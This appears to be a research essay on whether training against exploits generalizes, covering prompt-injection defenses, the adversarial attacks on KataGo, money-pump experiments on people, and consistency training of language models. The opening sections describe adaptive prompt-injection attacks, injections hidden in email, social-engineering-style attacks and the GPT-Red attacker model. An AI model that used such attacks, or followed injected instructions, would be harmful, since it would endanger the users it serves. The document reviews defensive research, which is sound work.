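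*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind continuously tests past, current and future versions of Gemini with attacks that adapt to its defenses. Adversarial training made Gemini more resistant to known attacks without noticeable harm to its other abilities. But many defenses that did well against a fixed set of attacks failed when the researchers changed the attacks slightly. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody can list every possible attack, so products built on Gemini need further layers of protection. They also found that models better at following instructions were sometimes easier to manipulate, so general progress does not remove the problem by itself.

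The attacks also change. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the social engineering that fraudsters use on people. An agent trained to recognize earlier attacks may face rather different ones later.

### Whether broader training would generalize

KataGo's retraining drew on a handful of attackers, nearly all of which used rings. Larger and more varied adversarial training might teach the general lesson, and Tseng and colleagues accept that a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. The obstacle is the amount of computing required. One of their less compute-intensive attackers took 1,401 GPU-days, so a hundred like it would take 140,100, more than three times the computing behind the May 2024 network.

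Language models make varied attacks easier to produce. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-Red* that models trained on small collections of attacks learn the particular patterns and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. Their remedy is an attacking model, also called GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained with about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. It was trained on many kinds of task and against many defending models. In preliminary experiments with a single defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks, much as the Go attackers did.

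During this practice, a defender earned reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task. This discourages avoidance rules such as refusing to read email, which would stop every attack hidden in an email but lose the reward for summarizing the user's inbox. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6, which it trained on GPT-Red's attacks, kept its ordinary abilities and did not start refusing legitimate requests.

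Retraining also helped GPT-5.6 resist attacks it had not been trained on. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on whole collections of tasks left out of training, including all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests, and up to 89%. It also resisted every attack from an earlier competition among human testers, except one that the scoring program had misjudged. When GPT-Red made new attempts on another set of tasks, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. KataGo's retraining did not produce comparable resistance to new attacks.

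But the last of these figures comes from an easier test than the one KataGo failed. GPT-Red could test and revise its attempts on GPT-5.6, but it had been trained only with models up to GPT-5.5. Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker against the finished defender, KataGo's May 2024 network. It won 75% of its games, compared with 3% for the old cyclic attacker. A version of GPT-Red trained against GPT-5.6 might likewise do much better than 4%. Wallace and colleagues plan to train stronger attackers, and write that robustness "remains far from solved".

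*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) is a smaller example that includes attacks from outside the training process. The researchers trained an attacking and a defending language model together, then tested the defender with three established methods that search for new attacks on a given model. These methods succeeded in 45% to 62% of test cases before training and 7% to 25% afterward. The highest remaining rate was for a method whose attacks are not readable text, while the training had concentrated on readable ones. Training thus also protected the defender against methods not used in its training, but less so when the attacks looked very different.

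This evidence suggests that training on varied attacks can produce a correction that generalizes to other exploits, though not to all of them. It gives less support to the idea that deployment will produce such a correction, because the variety came from attackers that OpenAI built and ran itself. Real exploiters can reveal a weakness, but the developer must then decide to look for related ones.

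A developer could build a similar attacker for money pumps and use a ledger to check automatically whether each attack succeeded. Training against prompt injection is unlikely to have the same effect, because an agent can ignore every planted instruction and still have inconsistent preferences. Several versions of GPT-5.6, for example, were among the models that gave inconsistent stock forecasts.

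## What exploitation teaches people in market experiments

KataGo offers only indirect evidence about preferences, but economists have tested people more directly. They found volunteers with inconsistent preferences, took money from them with a money pump, and checked whether they then became consistent, both on the same choices and on new ones.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

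The experiments use pairs of bets like this one, which appears in several studies:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Prize | Loss otherwise | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 35 in 36 | $4 | $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11 in 36 | $16 | $1.50 | $3.85 |

Many people choose a safer bet over a long shot but set a higher minimum selling price on the long shot. Economists call this a preference reversal. No single ranking of the two bets could produce both the choice and the prices.

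The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first reported such reversals in 1971. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) reports that in one of their experiments, people chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher in 42.5% of all responses, and did the opposite in only 3.1%. Simple carelessness would not explain such a lopsided result. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott then designed experiments to discredit the finding, but confirmed it. Among people playing for real money, 70% of choices of the safer bet contradicted the prices they gave, compared with 56% among people on fixed pay.

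Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990) concluded in *The causes of preference reversal* that reversals happen mainly because people overprice long shots. When setting a price, people probably start from the $16 prize and don't subtract enough for the low chance of winning it. The researchers also had people choose between each bet and a fixed sum between the prices they had given the two bets. Only 10% of the reversals the researchers could classify came from a cycle in the choices themselves. Most people preferred the fixed sum to the long shot, although they had priced the long shot higher.

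### Running the pump

Lichtenstein tried a money pump on a student who had taken part in an experiment with these bets, with the amounts scaled up and expressed in points. He had chosen the safer bet all three times, but had most recently priced the long shot at 550 points and the safer bet at 400. In the transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, she sells him the long shot for 550 points, exchanges it for the safer bet, which he prefers, and buys that back for 401. He ends up with neither bet and 149 fewer points.

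The student saw what was happening before the round was over and agreed that his answers were inconsistent. The money pump showed that at least one of them had to change, but not which one, and he could not decide. Pricing the long shot at 399 would have protected him, but he didn't want to sell the bet for so little, so he thought he would be doing it "just to make myself look rational". He would not have been happier playing the long shot either.

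Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien ran the pump for real money in 1985. People chose one bet from each of six pairs and priced all the bets, then repeated the whole task. Between the two runs, one group went through a round of the pump for every pair on which they had reversed. Braga reports that this group's average number of reversals fell by 34%, from 2.42 to 1.60, so most of the reversals remained after a single round. In a group that nobody exploited, the average fell by 11%, from 1.89 to 1.68. Exploitation therefore seems to have taught people more than practice alone, although the exploited group also started with more reversals and so had more room to improve.

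### Repeating the pump until people stop losing

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, showed each of 83 volunteers a pair of bets and asked which they preferred and what a fair price for each would be. The volunteers knew they would have to accept any trade that matched their answers. Anyone who reversed, by pricing the bet they preferred below the other one, lost real money to a money pump and answered again until their answers were consistent. The volunteers then did the same with a second pair and a third.

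On the first pair, 29 people reversed, and they took an average of 1.7 rounds to stop. The counts Braga reports allow a comparison between people who had already lost money and people who had not.

| Pair of bets | Reversals among people already exploited | Reversals among people not yet exploited |
|---|---|---|
| First | None exploited yet | 29 of 83 (35%) |
| Second | 5 of 29 (17%) | 11 of 54 (20%) |
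| Third | 1 of 40 (2.5%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |

Everyone in the middle column had reversed at least once, so without any learning they should have reversed more often than the others. On the third pair they reversed much less often. The numbers are small, but the lesson seems to have carried over to bets on which nobody had yet exploited them. The people who had never lost money also improved, perhaps because naturally consistent people made up a growing share of that group.

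Braga objects that nobody in this experiment could play a bet. The volunteers' only reason to care which bet they named or how they priced it was to avoid the pump. Someone could escape by naming either bet at random and pricing it higher than the other. The volunteers learned to give consistent answers, but they may not have changed how much they wanted either bet.

### Lessons that spread to choices nobody could exploit

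*Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2001) reports that people who had been exploited on ordinary bets also became more consistent on new, hypothetical choices, where they couldn't lose money. The prizes in these choices were experiences of nature, such as seeing a grizzly bear. People became more consistent mainly by putting lower values on the long shots. This suggests they had learned more than to watch out for the pump, since otherwise they should have gone back to their old answers once it was gone.

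Cherry and Shogren (2007), in *Rationality Crossovers*, then taught people about money pumps with made-up examples, without making them lose money, and found similar effects. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) review this work in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* and add that both real and hypothetical pumping tended to lower the prices people later put on unlikely prizes outside the paired tasks.

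This last result leaves some doubt about what people learned. They may have learned that their prices should agree with their choices, or they may have learned a simpler rule, that long shots are worth less than they seem. The simpler rule fits better, because people also lowered their prices for bets priced in isolation, where there was no choice to agree with. The rule works on new bets and counteracts the main cause of reversals, but it wouldn't help someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

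Changing the scale on which people state values could show whether they have learned to match their values to their choices or only to mark down long shots. Braga describes an experiment in which people valued each bet by naming an equally good chance of winning £10, and the two kinds of reversal were about equally common. On this scale, people who had only learned to mark down long shots would remove some reversals but create others, while people who had learned to match their values to their choices should have fewer of both kinds.

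### Markets punish only some mistakes

Loomes and colleagues doubt that these experiments say much about ordinary life, where hardly anyone gets money-pumped. People buy and sell at market prices, and professional traders who profit from price differences affect ordinary people only indirectly. Many economists have nevertheless expected repeated trading to make people consistent. To test this, Loomes and colleagues set out what they call the market discipline hypothesis, that people have consistent underlying preferences and, in repeated markets, tend to correct errors that have cost them something.

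Suppose five people bid for two identical tickets. Each of the two highest bidders gets a ticket and pays the third-highest bid. Each person's best policy is to bid exactly what a ticket is worth to them.

| Bidder | Ticket is worth | Bid | Result at a price of £4 | Does the error cost anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | £6 | £7 | Buys and gains £2 | No |
| Ben | £3 | £5 | Buys and loses £1 | Yes |
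| Cara | £4 | £4 | Doesn't buy | No error |
| Dev | £6 | £3 | Misses a ticket worth more than the price | Yes |
| Eve | £3 | £2 | Doesn't buy, and wouldn't want to at £4 | No |

Four of the five bids are wrong, but only Ben and Dev have reason to regret theirs. Suppose that in the next round Ben bids £3 and Dev bids £6. The price is still £4, Ana and Dev buy, and nobody has reason to regret their bid. Ana and Eve can keep bidding the wrong amounts forever, much as a trained model can keep a fault that never adds to its training loss. But the price is right, because it equals the third-highest true value. The hypothesis therefore predicts that inconsistencies will disappear from market prices but only shrink in individuals' bids.

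Loomes and colleagues tested this on 175 students in 33 groups of five or seven. The long shot offered a 19% chance of £18, and the safer bet an 81% chance of £4. In some auctions the students bid to buy a bet, and in others they owned it and named the lowest price they would accept. Each auction ran for six rounds, and the middle bid or asking price set the market price. At the end, each student chose between the two bets. The computer then picked one decision at random to carry out for real money.

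The experiment measured two inconsistencies: the reversal and the tendency to demand more to sell a bet than one would pay to buy it.

| Measure | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average asking price minus average bid, long shot | £1.46 | £0.53 |
| Average asking price minus average bid, safer bet | £0.60 | £0.40 |
| Reversals by asking prices, usual kind / opposite kind | 49 / 10 | 42 / 19 |
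| Reversals by bids, usual kind / opposite kind | 39 / 10 | 41 / 12 |

As the hypothesis predicts, the gap between asking prices and bids shrank, both among individuals and in market prices. The market gap fell to £0.20 for the long shot and £0.15 for the safer bet, small enough to be due to chance. But the total number of reversals rose slightly, from 59 to 61 when measured by asking prices and from 49 to 53 when measured by bids.

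There is less evidence on market prices for reversals than for the gap. A group as a whole counted as reversing if most of its members chose the safer bet but the long shot had the higher price. Between the first and last rounds, the number of groups that reversed fell from 10 to 3 in the selling auctions and rose from 5 to 8 in the buying auctions. These numbers are too small for a useful statistical test. By round 6, the 58 students whose own asking prices were close to the market price on both bets reversed much like everyone else, though they should have been the most consistent. Of these students, 17 reversed in the usual way and 5 in the opposite way.

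### Why the auction corrected one inconsistency and not the other

Loomes and colleagues suggest that the gap came partly from habits of haggling. Sellers ask for more than they would accept, and buyers offer less than they would pay. In these auctions haggling can only lose them a good trade, and they can notice this after a few rounds. The mistake of overpricing a long shot comes instead from how people turn a bet into a sum of money, and they can keep making it after they understand the auction perfectly.

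A student who asked £5 for the long shot learned the market price and whether she had sold. She couldn't tell from this that she would pick the safer bet in a direct choice between the two, which came only at the end. In the money-pump experiments, by contrast, the experimenter used answers the volunteers had just given to take a definite sum from them within minutes, so they could see both the loss and which answers had caused it. Since made-up examples had similar effects, seeing this connection may matter more than losing the money.

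An earlier experiment seems to contradict this, because reversals declined without a money pump. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (Cox and Grether, 1996), groups of five took part in five auctions in a row for each bet. The person with the lowest asking price sold the bet at the second-lowest asking price. By the fifth auction, prices mostly agreed with choices. Braga reports that, among people trading for real money who chose the safer bet, 75% priced the long shot higher in the first auction but only 27.8% did in the fifth. Over the same auctions, however, the share of those who chose the long shot but priced the safer bet higher rose from 8.3% to 33.3%.

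### Drifting toward the market price

The rival explanation for results like these is that people unsure of a bet's value move their prices toward the last market price, even if that price is irrelevant to what the bet is worth to them. Loomes and colleagues call this shaping.

An invented example shows how shaping can reduce reversals. Suppose five people state asking prices for the long shot and the safer bet, and the second-lowest price for each bet becomes its market price. The market prices are £2.50 for the long shot and £2.80 for the safer bet. Everyone then moves their asking prices halfway toward the market prices.

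| Person | Long shot, before | Safer bet, before | Long shot, after | Safer bet, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2.00 | £2.60 | £2.25 | £2.70 |
| 2 | £2.50 | £2.80 | £2.50 | £2.80 |
| 3 | £3.50 | £3.40 | £3.00 | £3.10 |
| 4 | £5.00 | £3.00 | £3.75 | £2.90 |
| 5 | £7.00 | £3.20 | £4.75 | £3.00 |

Three people priced the long shot above the safer bet before the drift, and only two did after it. The average price of the long shot fell by 75p, compared with 10p for the safer bet, because prices for the long shot were more spread out. If person 3 prefers the safer bet, a reversal has disappeared, although nobody has learned anything about their own preferences.

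An experiment with coffee mugs supports this account. Knetsch, Tang and Thaler ran repeated auctions in groups of ten. When the second-highest bid or second-lowest asking price set the market price, bids rose and asking prices fell over time. When the ninth-highest bid or ninth-lowest asking price set it, bids fell and asking prices rose. If market experience revealed people's true values, changing the pricing rule should not have reversed the direction in which bids and asking prices moved.

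Loomes and colleagues used the middle price because it stays the same when other prices drift toward it, so shaping can't explain why the gap between market prices fell. But their design also removed the chance to learn from playing bets between trades. In Cox and Grether's auctions, four of the five people kept their bet each time and played it. Braga points out that the possible loss didn't influence people's first asking prices but did affect later ones, perhaps because they had lost money on long shots by then. In the experiment by Loomes and colleagues, nobody played a bet until the end, so it doesn't show whether reversals would survive repeated trading in which people also play the bets they keep along the way.

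### Children who learned to trade

In *The Market*, List and Millimet (2004) studied months of real trading by children aged 6 to 18 at a shopping mall that hosted sports card shows. Each child chose from 11 sets of combinations of juice boxes and bags of chips, and the researchers counted contradictions between the choices. For example, a child might take 2 juices and 3 bags when 4 juices and 2 bags were available, and later take 4 juices and 2 bags when 3 juices and 3 bags were available. The first choice implies that the child likes 2 juices and 3 bags at least as much as 4 juices and 2 bags. The second implies that the child likes 4 juices and 2 bags at least as much as 3 juices and 3 bags. Together, they imply that the child likes 2 juices and 3 bags at least as much as the same number of bags with an extra juice, which contradicts preferring more to less.

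Of the children already active in the card market, 66% had no contradictions, compared with 34% of the others. Consistent children might be more drawn to trading, so the researchers gave some of the others about $25 worth of cards to get them started. Whether a child received cards depended on the hour they came to the mall. Seven months later, the children who returned chose among packs of gum and candy bars. Those who had received cards and traded them had 1.93 fewer contradictions on average than before, while those who had received none and stayed out of the market had 0.09 more. Children who became regular traders had 3.58 fewer, and those who only traded away their gift had 0.43 fewer.

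This is the best sign in these experiments that ordinary trading can improve consistency in a different area, but the evidence is weak. Only 73 of the 219 children new to the market came back, and the regular traders had chosen to continue. Among all the returning children, 23 of the 42 who got the gift improved, compared with 12 of the 31 who didn't, a difference of 16 percentage points with a standard error of 12. In a second analysis, List and Millimet (2005, *Bounding the Impact of Market Experience on Rationality*) allowed for children who had not done what the experiment intended. They estimated that market experience would raise the chance of improvement by 6.4 to 36.9 points. When they also allowed for the small sample, the range widened to −13.0 to 54.4.

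If the effect is real, it is an exception to the pattern in the other experiments, since nobody ran a money pump on the children or explained their contradictions to them. Face-to-face trading may provide some of the same clarity, because a child swaps one particular card for another and can soon find out from the next dealer whether it was a bad deal.

### How people avoid confidence tricks

Loomes and colleagues write that, outside the laboratory, transparent money pumps usually occur only in confidence tricks. They suggest that people protect themselves from these tricks less by having consistent preferences than by simple habits, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by email. Such avoidance rules work equally well for people whose preferences contain many cycles.

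Chu and Chu's volunteers could not use a rule like this, because they had to accept every trade that matched their answers. They could stop losing only by changing those answers. Their quick progress therefore doesn't show what people would learn if they could refuse trades, which is easier than working out which of two preferences to give up.

Competition also protects people with inconsistent preferences. Loomes and colleagues note that a money pump requires a trader with no competitors. Lichtenstein could charge her student 550 points for the long shot because nobody else was selling it. Rival sellers would have undercut her until the price came close to the 385 points that the bet pays on average. The student could then have kept his inconsistent preferences and lost few points, so he would have had little reason to examine them.

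## Whether training against inconsistency generalizes in language models

The fifth premise of the argument is that if a developer does learn of the printer agent's $60 loss and trains the model against it, the model will also become more consistent in other cases. People who lost money on one pair of bets became more consistent on new pairs, but KataGo remained vulnerable to new versions of the same attack after retraining. Several studies have trained language models to be more consistent and tested them on cases outside the training.

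How much a successful test proves depends on how far it departs from the training. The possibilities form a rough ladder.

| Rung | What changes | Test for the printer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Same case | Nothing | The same three exchanges |
| New wording | How the trader describes the offers | The same exchanges, presented as upgrades with a service charge |
| New subject matter | The goods | A loop of hotel rooms or insurance policies |
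| New kind of inconsistency | The type of contradiction | Probabilities that allow a Dutch book |
| New stakes | The amounts | A loop in which each exchange costs $20,000 |

A coherent agent would pass all five tests, while a patched agent will pass only the first and perhaps the second. The tests must also include some offers worth accepting, to detect an agent that has just learned to refuse offers.

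### A trader that supplies the penalty

Training usually scores each answer separately, so a contradiction between two answers adds nothing to the training loss. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, added a penalty for such contradictions. A program bets against the probabilities a model states, and the penalty is the profit the program can guarantee per unit staked.

Some of the bets exploit a claim and its denial. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.70 to the claim that one mountain is higher than another, and 0.50 to the denial. The trader sells half a ticket on each, which brings in 0.60, and pays out 0.50 because exactly one of them wins. The guaranteed profit is 0.10, or in general

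|p(claim) + p(denial) − 1| / 2.

Other bets exploit a change of format. The model gives a probability for the same claim twice, once as a yes-or-no question in Russian and once as a true-or-false question in English. If its probabilities are 0.70 and 0.50, the trader buys half a ticket at a price of 0.50 and sells half a ticket at 0.70, again for a profit of 0.10.

Dragonevskiy chose these targets after finding little to correct elsewhere. In four small models, the median loss across several kinds of contradiction within a single format was below 0.05, the planned stopping threshold. The larger losses came from denials and changes of format.

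The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Training rewarded correct answers to factual questions and penalized the trader's profit. In the first experiment, the median loss on denials fell from 0.237 to 0.003, but in two of the four runs the model could no longer do better than guessing on questions that chain several comparisons together. Dragonevskiy found two forms of this collapse. In one, the model gave every claim a probability of 50%, which no trader can exploit because the probabilities of a claim and its denial then add up to 1. In the other, it gave extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but were unrelated to the truth.

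The next experiment therefore added an anchor, a penalty of (p − t)² on claims whose truth is known, where t is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. It also gave the trader's profit less weight. The results are averages over ten runs, measured on claims not used in training.

| Measure | Before training | Trained on facts only | Trained with the trader and the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on denials (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
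| Profit across formats (mean) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Loss on transitivity (mean), not trained | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 73.0% | 94.0% | 91.4% |

Eight of the ten runs met the stability requirement. Of the other two, one had clearly deteriorated and one missed the required accuracy on chains by one percentage point. Consistency therefore reduced accuracy little or not at all, but only when the model also had to get some answers right. A developer that penalized only recorded losses would risk getting an agent that no longer commits to choices.

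To test whether the trader was necessary, Dragonevskiy trained the model with the anchor alone. Profit across formats was 0.137, no better than after training on facts only. The loss on denials fell to 0.118, because the anchor pushes a true claim toward 1 and its denial toward 0, which sum to 1 as they should. Adding the trader reduced this loss by a further factor of about 80.

In a further experiment, the trader was a small network that had to learn which bets to make. It divided its stakes between four real opportunities and four decoys without being told which were which, and learned to put 75% on the real ones, up from about half. The model it trained was as consistent as before, though less reliable on chains of comparisons. This setup is closer to exploitation after deployment, where traders have to look for weaknesses, but half of the candidates here were real.

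### How far the trader's correction spread

The new claims came from the same templates as the training claims, so success on them shows only limited generalization. To test new wording, Dragonevskiy used a second model, Phi-3.5, and replaced the Russian phrase for "it is not the case that" with one for "it is false that". The median loss on denials was practically zero with the familiar phrase and 0.0052 with the new one, compared with 0.126 for a model trained only on facts. Most of the correction carried over, but the test used only one new phrase, and nobody has yet tested the method on ordinary text.

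Violations of transitivity are a kind of inconsistency the training didn't cover, since exploiting them takes three bets and the training used only pairs. To be consistent, a model that gives 0.9 to "A is higher than B" and 0.9 to "B is higher than C" must give at least 0.8 to "A is higher than C". The trained models did better on this than the original, but there was little room to improve. Exploitability fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015, which would save about $2 on $1,000 of bets. The comparison with training on facts only is more impressive. Training on facts only made the model more than five times as exploitable on transitivity, and training with the trader prevented this increase.

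Another untrained pattern was that two claims joined by "and" can't be more probable together than either is alone. In the first experiment, the loss on this pattern was 0.070 before training and 0.069 after training with the trader, so the trader again prevented a deterioration (to 0.118) without producing a gain. These rules also concern facts rather than preferences, so a model could be perfectly consistent about the heights of mountains and still prefer printer A to B, B to C and C to A.

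A program can check all 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples in a set of a hundred claims for coherence. But checking all the claims together is an NP-complete problem, which means that all known methods can take impractically long on large sets. Dragonevskiy concludes that any real system can be coherent only to some degree. Andrews and Sarkar saw the practical effect when the most coherent of their 15 models became easier to exploit after they added questions linking two stocks.

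Results were mixed for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The median loss on denials fell from 0.118 to zero, and profit across formats fell from 0.059 to 0.030. But one of the four runs collapsed, and another narrowly failed the stability test. Four more runs, with either a weaker trader or a stronger anchor, all stayed stable, so the settings probably need adjusting for each model size.

The larger model also revealed a weakness in the measure. Even before training, it assigned probabilities near 0 or 1 to most claims. A model that assigns a probability near 1 to a claim and near 0 to its denial passes the test even if it has no grounds for such extreme probabilities. Part of the apparently greater coherence of larger models in this family is therefore overconfidence.

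The strongest current models have fewer simple inconsistencies for training to remove. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven models' probabilities for an event matched the average of their probabilities under each possible explanation, weighted by the probability they gave each explanation. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came closest, with average gaps equivalent to about two and three percentage points for an event near 50%. The models passed simpler checks in almost every case, so training on those checks would give the strongest models very little to learn from.

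### Why imitation produces different prices for one claim

Dragonevskiy also proves that a model can acquire inconsistent probabilities by learning its training text perfectly. Suppose two authors wrote equal amounts of the text. One always asserts a certain claim, and writes formally 70% of the time and informally otherwise. The other always denies the claim, and writes formally only 30% of the time.

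A perfect imitator uses the style of a question to judge which author it is continuing. For a formal question, the chance that it is the first author is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7.

The model therefore gives the claim a probability of 0.7 in a formal conversation and 0.3 in an informal one. A trader can buy a ticket for 0.30 in the informal conversation and sell one for 0.70 in the formal one. The payouts on the two tickets cancel whether the claim is true or false, so the trader keeps 0.40. In general, if the authors' shares are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, the trader makes ρ on each pair of tickets.

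Each author is consistent, and so is the model within either conversation. Training a larger model on more text would only make it imitate the authors more exactly. Training removes the weakness only if it compares answers to the same question in different contexts.

Style is evidence about who wrote a text, so one could object that the model is reasoning correctly. Dragonevskiy agrees that style is evidence of authorship, but replies that a customer chooses the style of a question freely, and this choice has no bearing on whether the claim is true. An assistant should therefore give the claim the same probability whatever the style of the question.

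The theorem applies to pure imitation, but developers train their models further after that stage. The gaps between Russian and English are what one would expect from the theorem, but a weaker command of one language could also explain them. The gaps also did not change steadily with size in the untrained models. The average profit was 0.15 at 1.5 billion weights, 0.02 at 3 billion and 0.06 at 7 billion.

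If the theorem describes deployed models, it strengthens one part of the case for learning from exploitation. A trader who buys in one conversation and sells in another is comparing the model's choices across the two, which training on text does not do. But the developer benefits only if it can connect the two conversations.

### Decisions when only the costs change

An agent that acts on its probabilities can also contradict itself by letting the consequences of a mistake influence what it believes, or by choosing an action that its beliefs don't support. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, measured both in six small models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families, using cases from 20 public datasets on subjects such as loans, hospital readmissions and machine failures.

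In one case, an adviser must decide whether to give a student extra support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000. If p is the probability of dropping out, helping has the lower expected cost when

(1 − p) × 100 ≤ p × 1,000, that is, when p ≥ 100/1,100 ≈ 9.1%.

A model that estimates the risk at 30% should therefore help. Swapping the two costs raises the threshold to 90.9%, so the same model should then do nothing. Its risk estimate should stay at 30%, because the student hasn't changed.

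Yamin and colleagues first asked each model for its probability without mentioning any costs, and averaged five answers. They then presented the decision with five pairs of costs and in eight framings, such as an insurance policy, a bet or a choice between a flat fee and a contingent one. They trained the model to give its own earlier probability and choose the action that followed from it. They never told the model what had happened.

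They kept five of the 20 subjects out of training entirely and held out two framings at a time. In some runs, the training data still included a similar framing. For instance, a model that wasn't trained on the insurance version was still trained on another in which a fixed payment protects against a loss. In other runs, they removed the whole class of framings.

Before training, between a quarter and a half of the models' immediate decisions contradicted the probability they gave in the same answer. Mentioning costs also moved the probabilities by about 16 to 24 percentage points more than random variation would explain. Training reduced both errors for every model in every condition, and brought that shift down to between 2 and 12 points.

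| Test condition | Decisions that contradict the stated probability | Shift in the probability itself |
|---|---|---|
| New subject | Within 3 percentage points of familiar subjects for five models, and lower for the sixth | Two to three times as large as on familiar subjects |
| New framing, with a similar one in training | More than on familiar framings | At most 2 points larger |
| New framing, with its whole class left out | More again: 16% to 43% | At most 2 points larger |

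Therefore, neither new subject matter nor new wording is always the harder test. The rule for choosing an action carried over to new subjects but depended on how the problem was presented. The habit of keeping a belief fixed depended on the subject instead, and carried over to new presentations.

A trader could exploit the remaining dependence on framing. For example, an agent that puts the chance of a printer failing at 20% might pay $30 for a warranty that pays $100 if the printer fails, then sell the same contract for $15 when someone presents it as a bet. The agent would lose $15 whether or not the printer fails.

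The models did better when they wrote out their reasoning. After training, three of the larger ones contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of decisions with familiar framings, compared with 5% to 8% when the researchers prompted the untrained versions to reason. But when a whole class of framings was new, three of the six models did worse than their untrained versions, probably because they had learned the calculation for the payoffs they had seen and misapplied it to payoffs arranged differently.

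Yamin and colleagues also trained models to decline to choose when the case left out one of the costs. When answering directly, five of the six models recognized what was missing at least 93% of the time. But these models chose the wrong action in 12% to 27% of the complete cases, and all but the two smallest did worse on those cases than untrained versions prompted to reason. The best arrangement used one model to detect missing information and another to decide, and it was right 88% to 99% of the time for five of the six models. A purchasing agent trained to turn down suspicious offers might likewise need separate training in handling good ones.

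The researchers supplied the costs in all these cases, so the models learned to apply someone else's values to their own beliefs. That would help an assistant that works for a customer, but the experiments don't show whether training can remove a cycle from a model's own preferences.

### Penalties that need no correct answers

A developer can look for such cycles without deciding which preference is right. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) identifies three kinds of inconsistency that a program can measure from a model's answers alone. One is contradictory probabilities, measured by the profit from the best Dutch book, as in the study of stock forecasts.

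Choices under a budget are another. Suppose an agent has $10 to spend on paper and ink on each of two days.

| Day | Price of paper | Price of ink | The agent buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 paper, 4 ink | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 paper, 2 ink | $8 |

On Monday the agent paid $10 for a basket when it could have bought Tuesday's basket for $8. On Tuesday it paid $10 for Tuesday's basket when it could have bought Monday's for $8. No ranking in which more is better than less fits both choices. A trader who bought each basket on the day it cost $8 and sold it to the agent at the other day's price of $10 would make $4. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a set of choices contains no such contradiction, either directly or through a longer chain of choices, some consistent ranking explains all of them.

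The usual penalty is the share of the budget that one has to ignore before the contradictions disappear, which is 20% in this example. Economists have also devised measures of how much money a trader could extract, but these can jump when the agent's choices change slightly. That makes them less suitable for training, which relies on small changes to the weights producing small changes in the penalty. The size of a recorded money-pump loss has the same drawback.

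The third kind concerns investments whose payoffs depend on what happens. A program checks whether one set of probabilities and one set of values could together explain all of the model's choices. This test would detect a model that has coherent probabilities and consistent preferences but fails to combine them. Andrews knows of no study that has applied it to language models.

None of these penalties determines what a model should believe or want. Andrews warns that a fully consistent model could have terrible beliefs and goals, so a developer still needs other training to get those right. The penalties can also rule out reasonable behavior. For example, the standard test for investments counts being more cautious when the odds are unknown as a violation.

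Some training has improved consistency without measuring it. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) rewarded an 8-billion-parameter model for accurate forecasts. Exploitable contradictions between its forecasts fell by 15% overall and by 75% for claims joined by "and", though forecasts of an event and its opposite became less consistent. This supports the idea that ordinary work can correct some inconsistencies without anyone exploiting them. But Dragonevskiy's models became less consistent when trained only on correct facts, so the effect is not dependable.

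The best evidence that this training generalizes to new kinds of inconsistency comes from work on irrelevant cues. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) describes a method that trains a model to answer a question containing a misleading cue as it would without the cue. Training on one type of cue reduced the effect of eight others. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used a similar method to make a much larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, less susceptible to irrelevant cues.

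The method requires a version of the question without the cue, so it can't be used on a model's preference for whichever option comes first, because every list has an order. A trader could keep exploiting that preference unless the correction spread from training on some other cue. The training also teaches a model to ignore irrelevant details, but a model that does this perfectly can still have cyclic preferences over things that matter.

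### From small stakes to large ones

A developer can afford to let an agent lose $20 in training but not $20 million, so it matters whether lessons from small losses carry over to large ones. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained models to be cautious in gambles with small prizes. They then had the models choose between a safe option called "Cooperate" and a gamble for an astronomically large prize. An 8-billion-parameter model chose the safe option about 2% of the time before training and about 70% of the time after training with the most successful methods.

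The effect is large, but the model still took the gamble about three times in ten. Caution is also only one tendency, so an agent can become more cautious without becoming more consistent. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) made models more cautious by a different method, but leaves open whether the resulting preferences are coherent.

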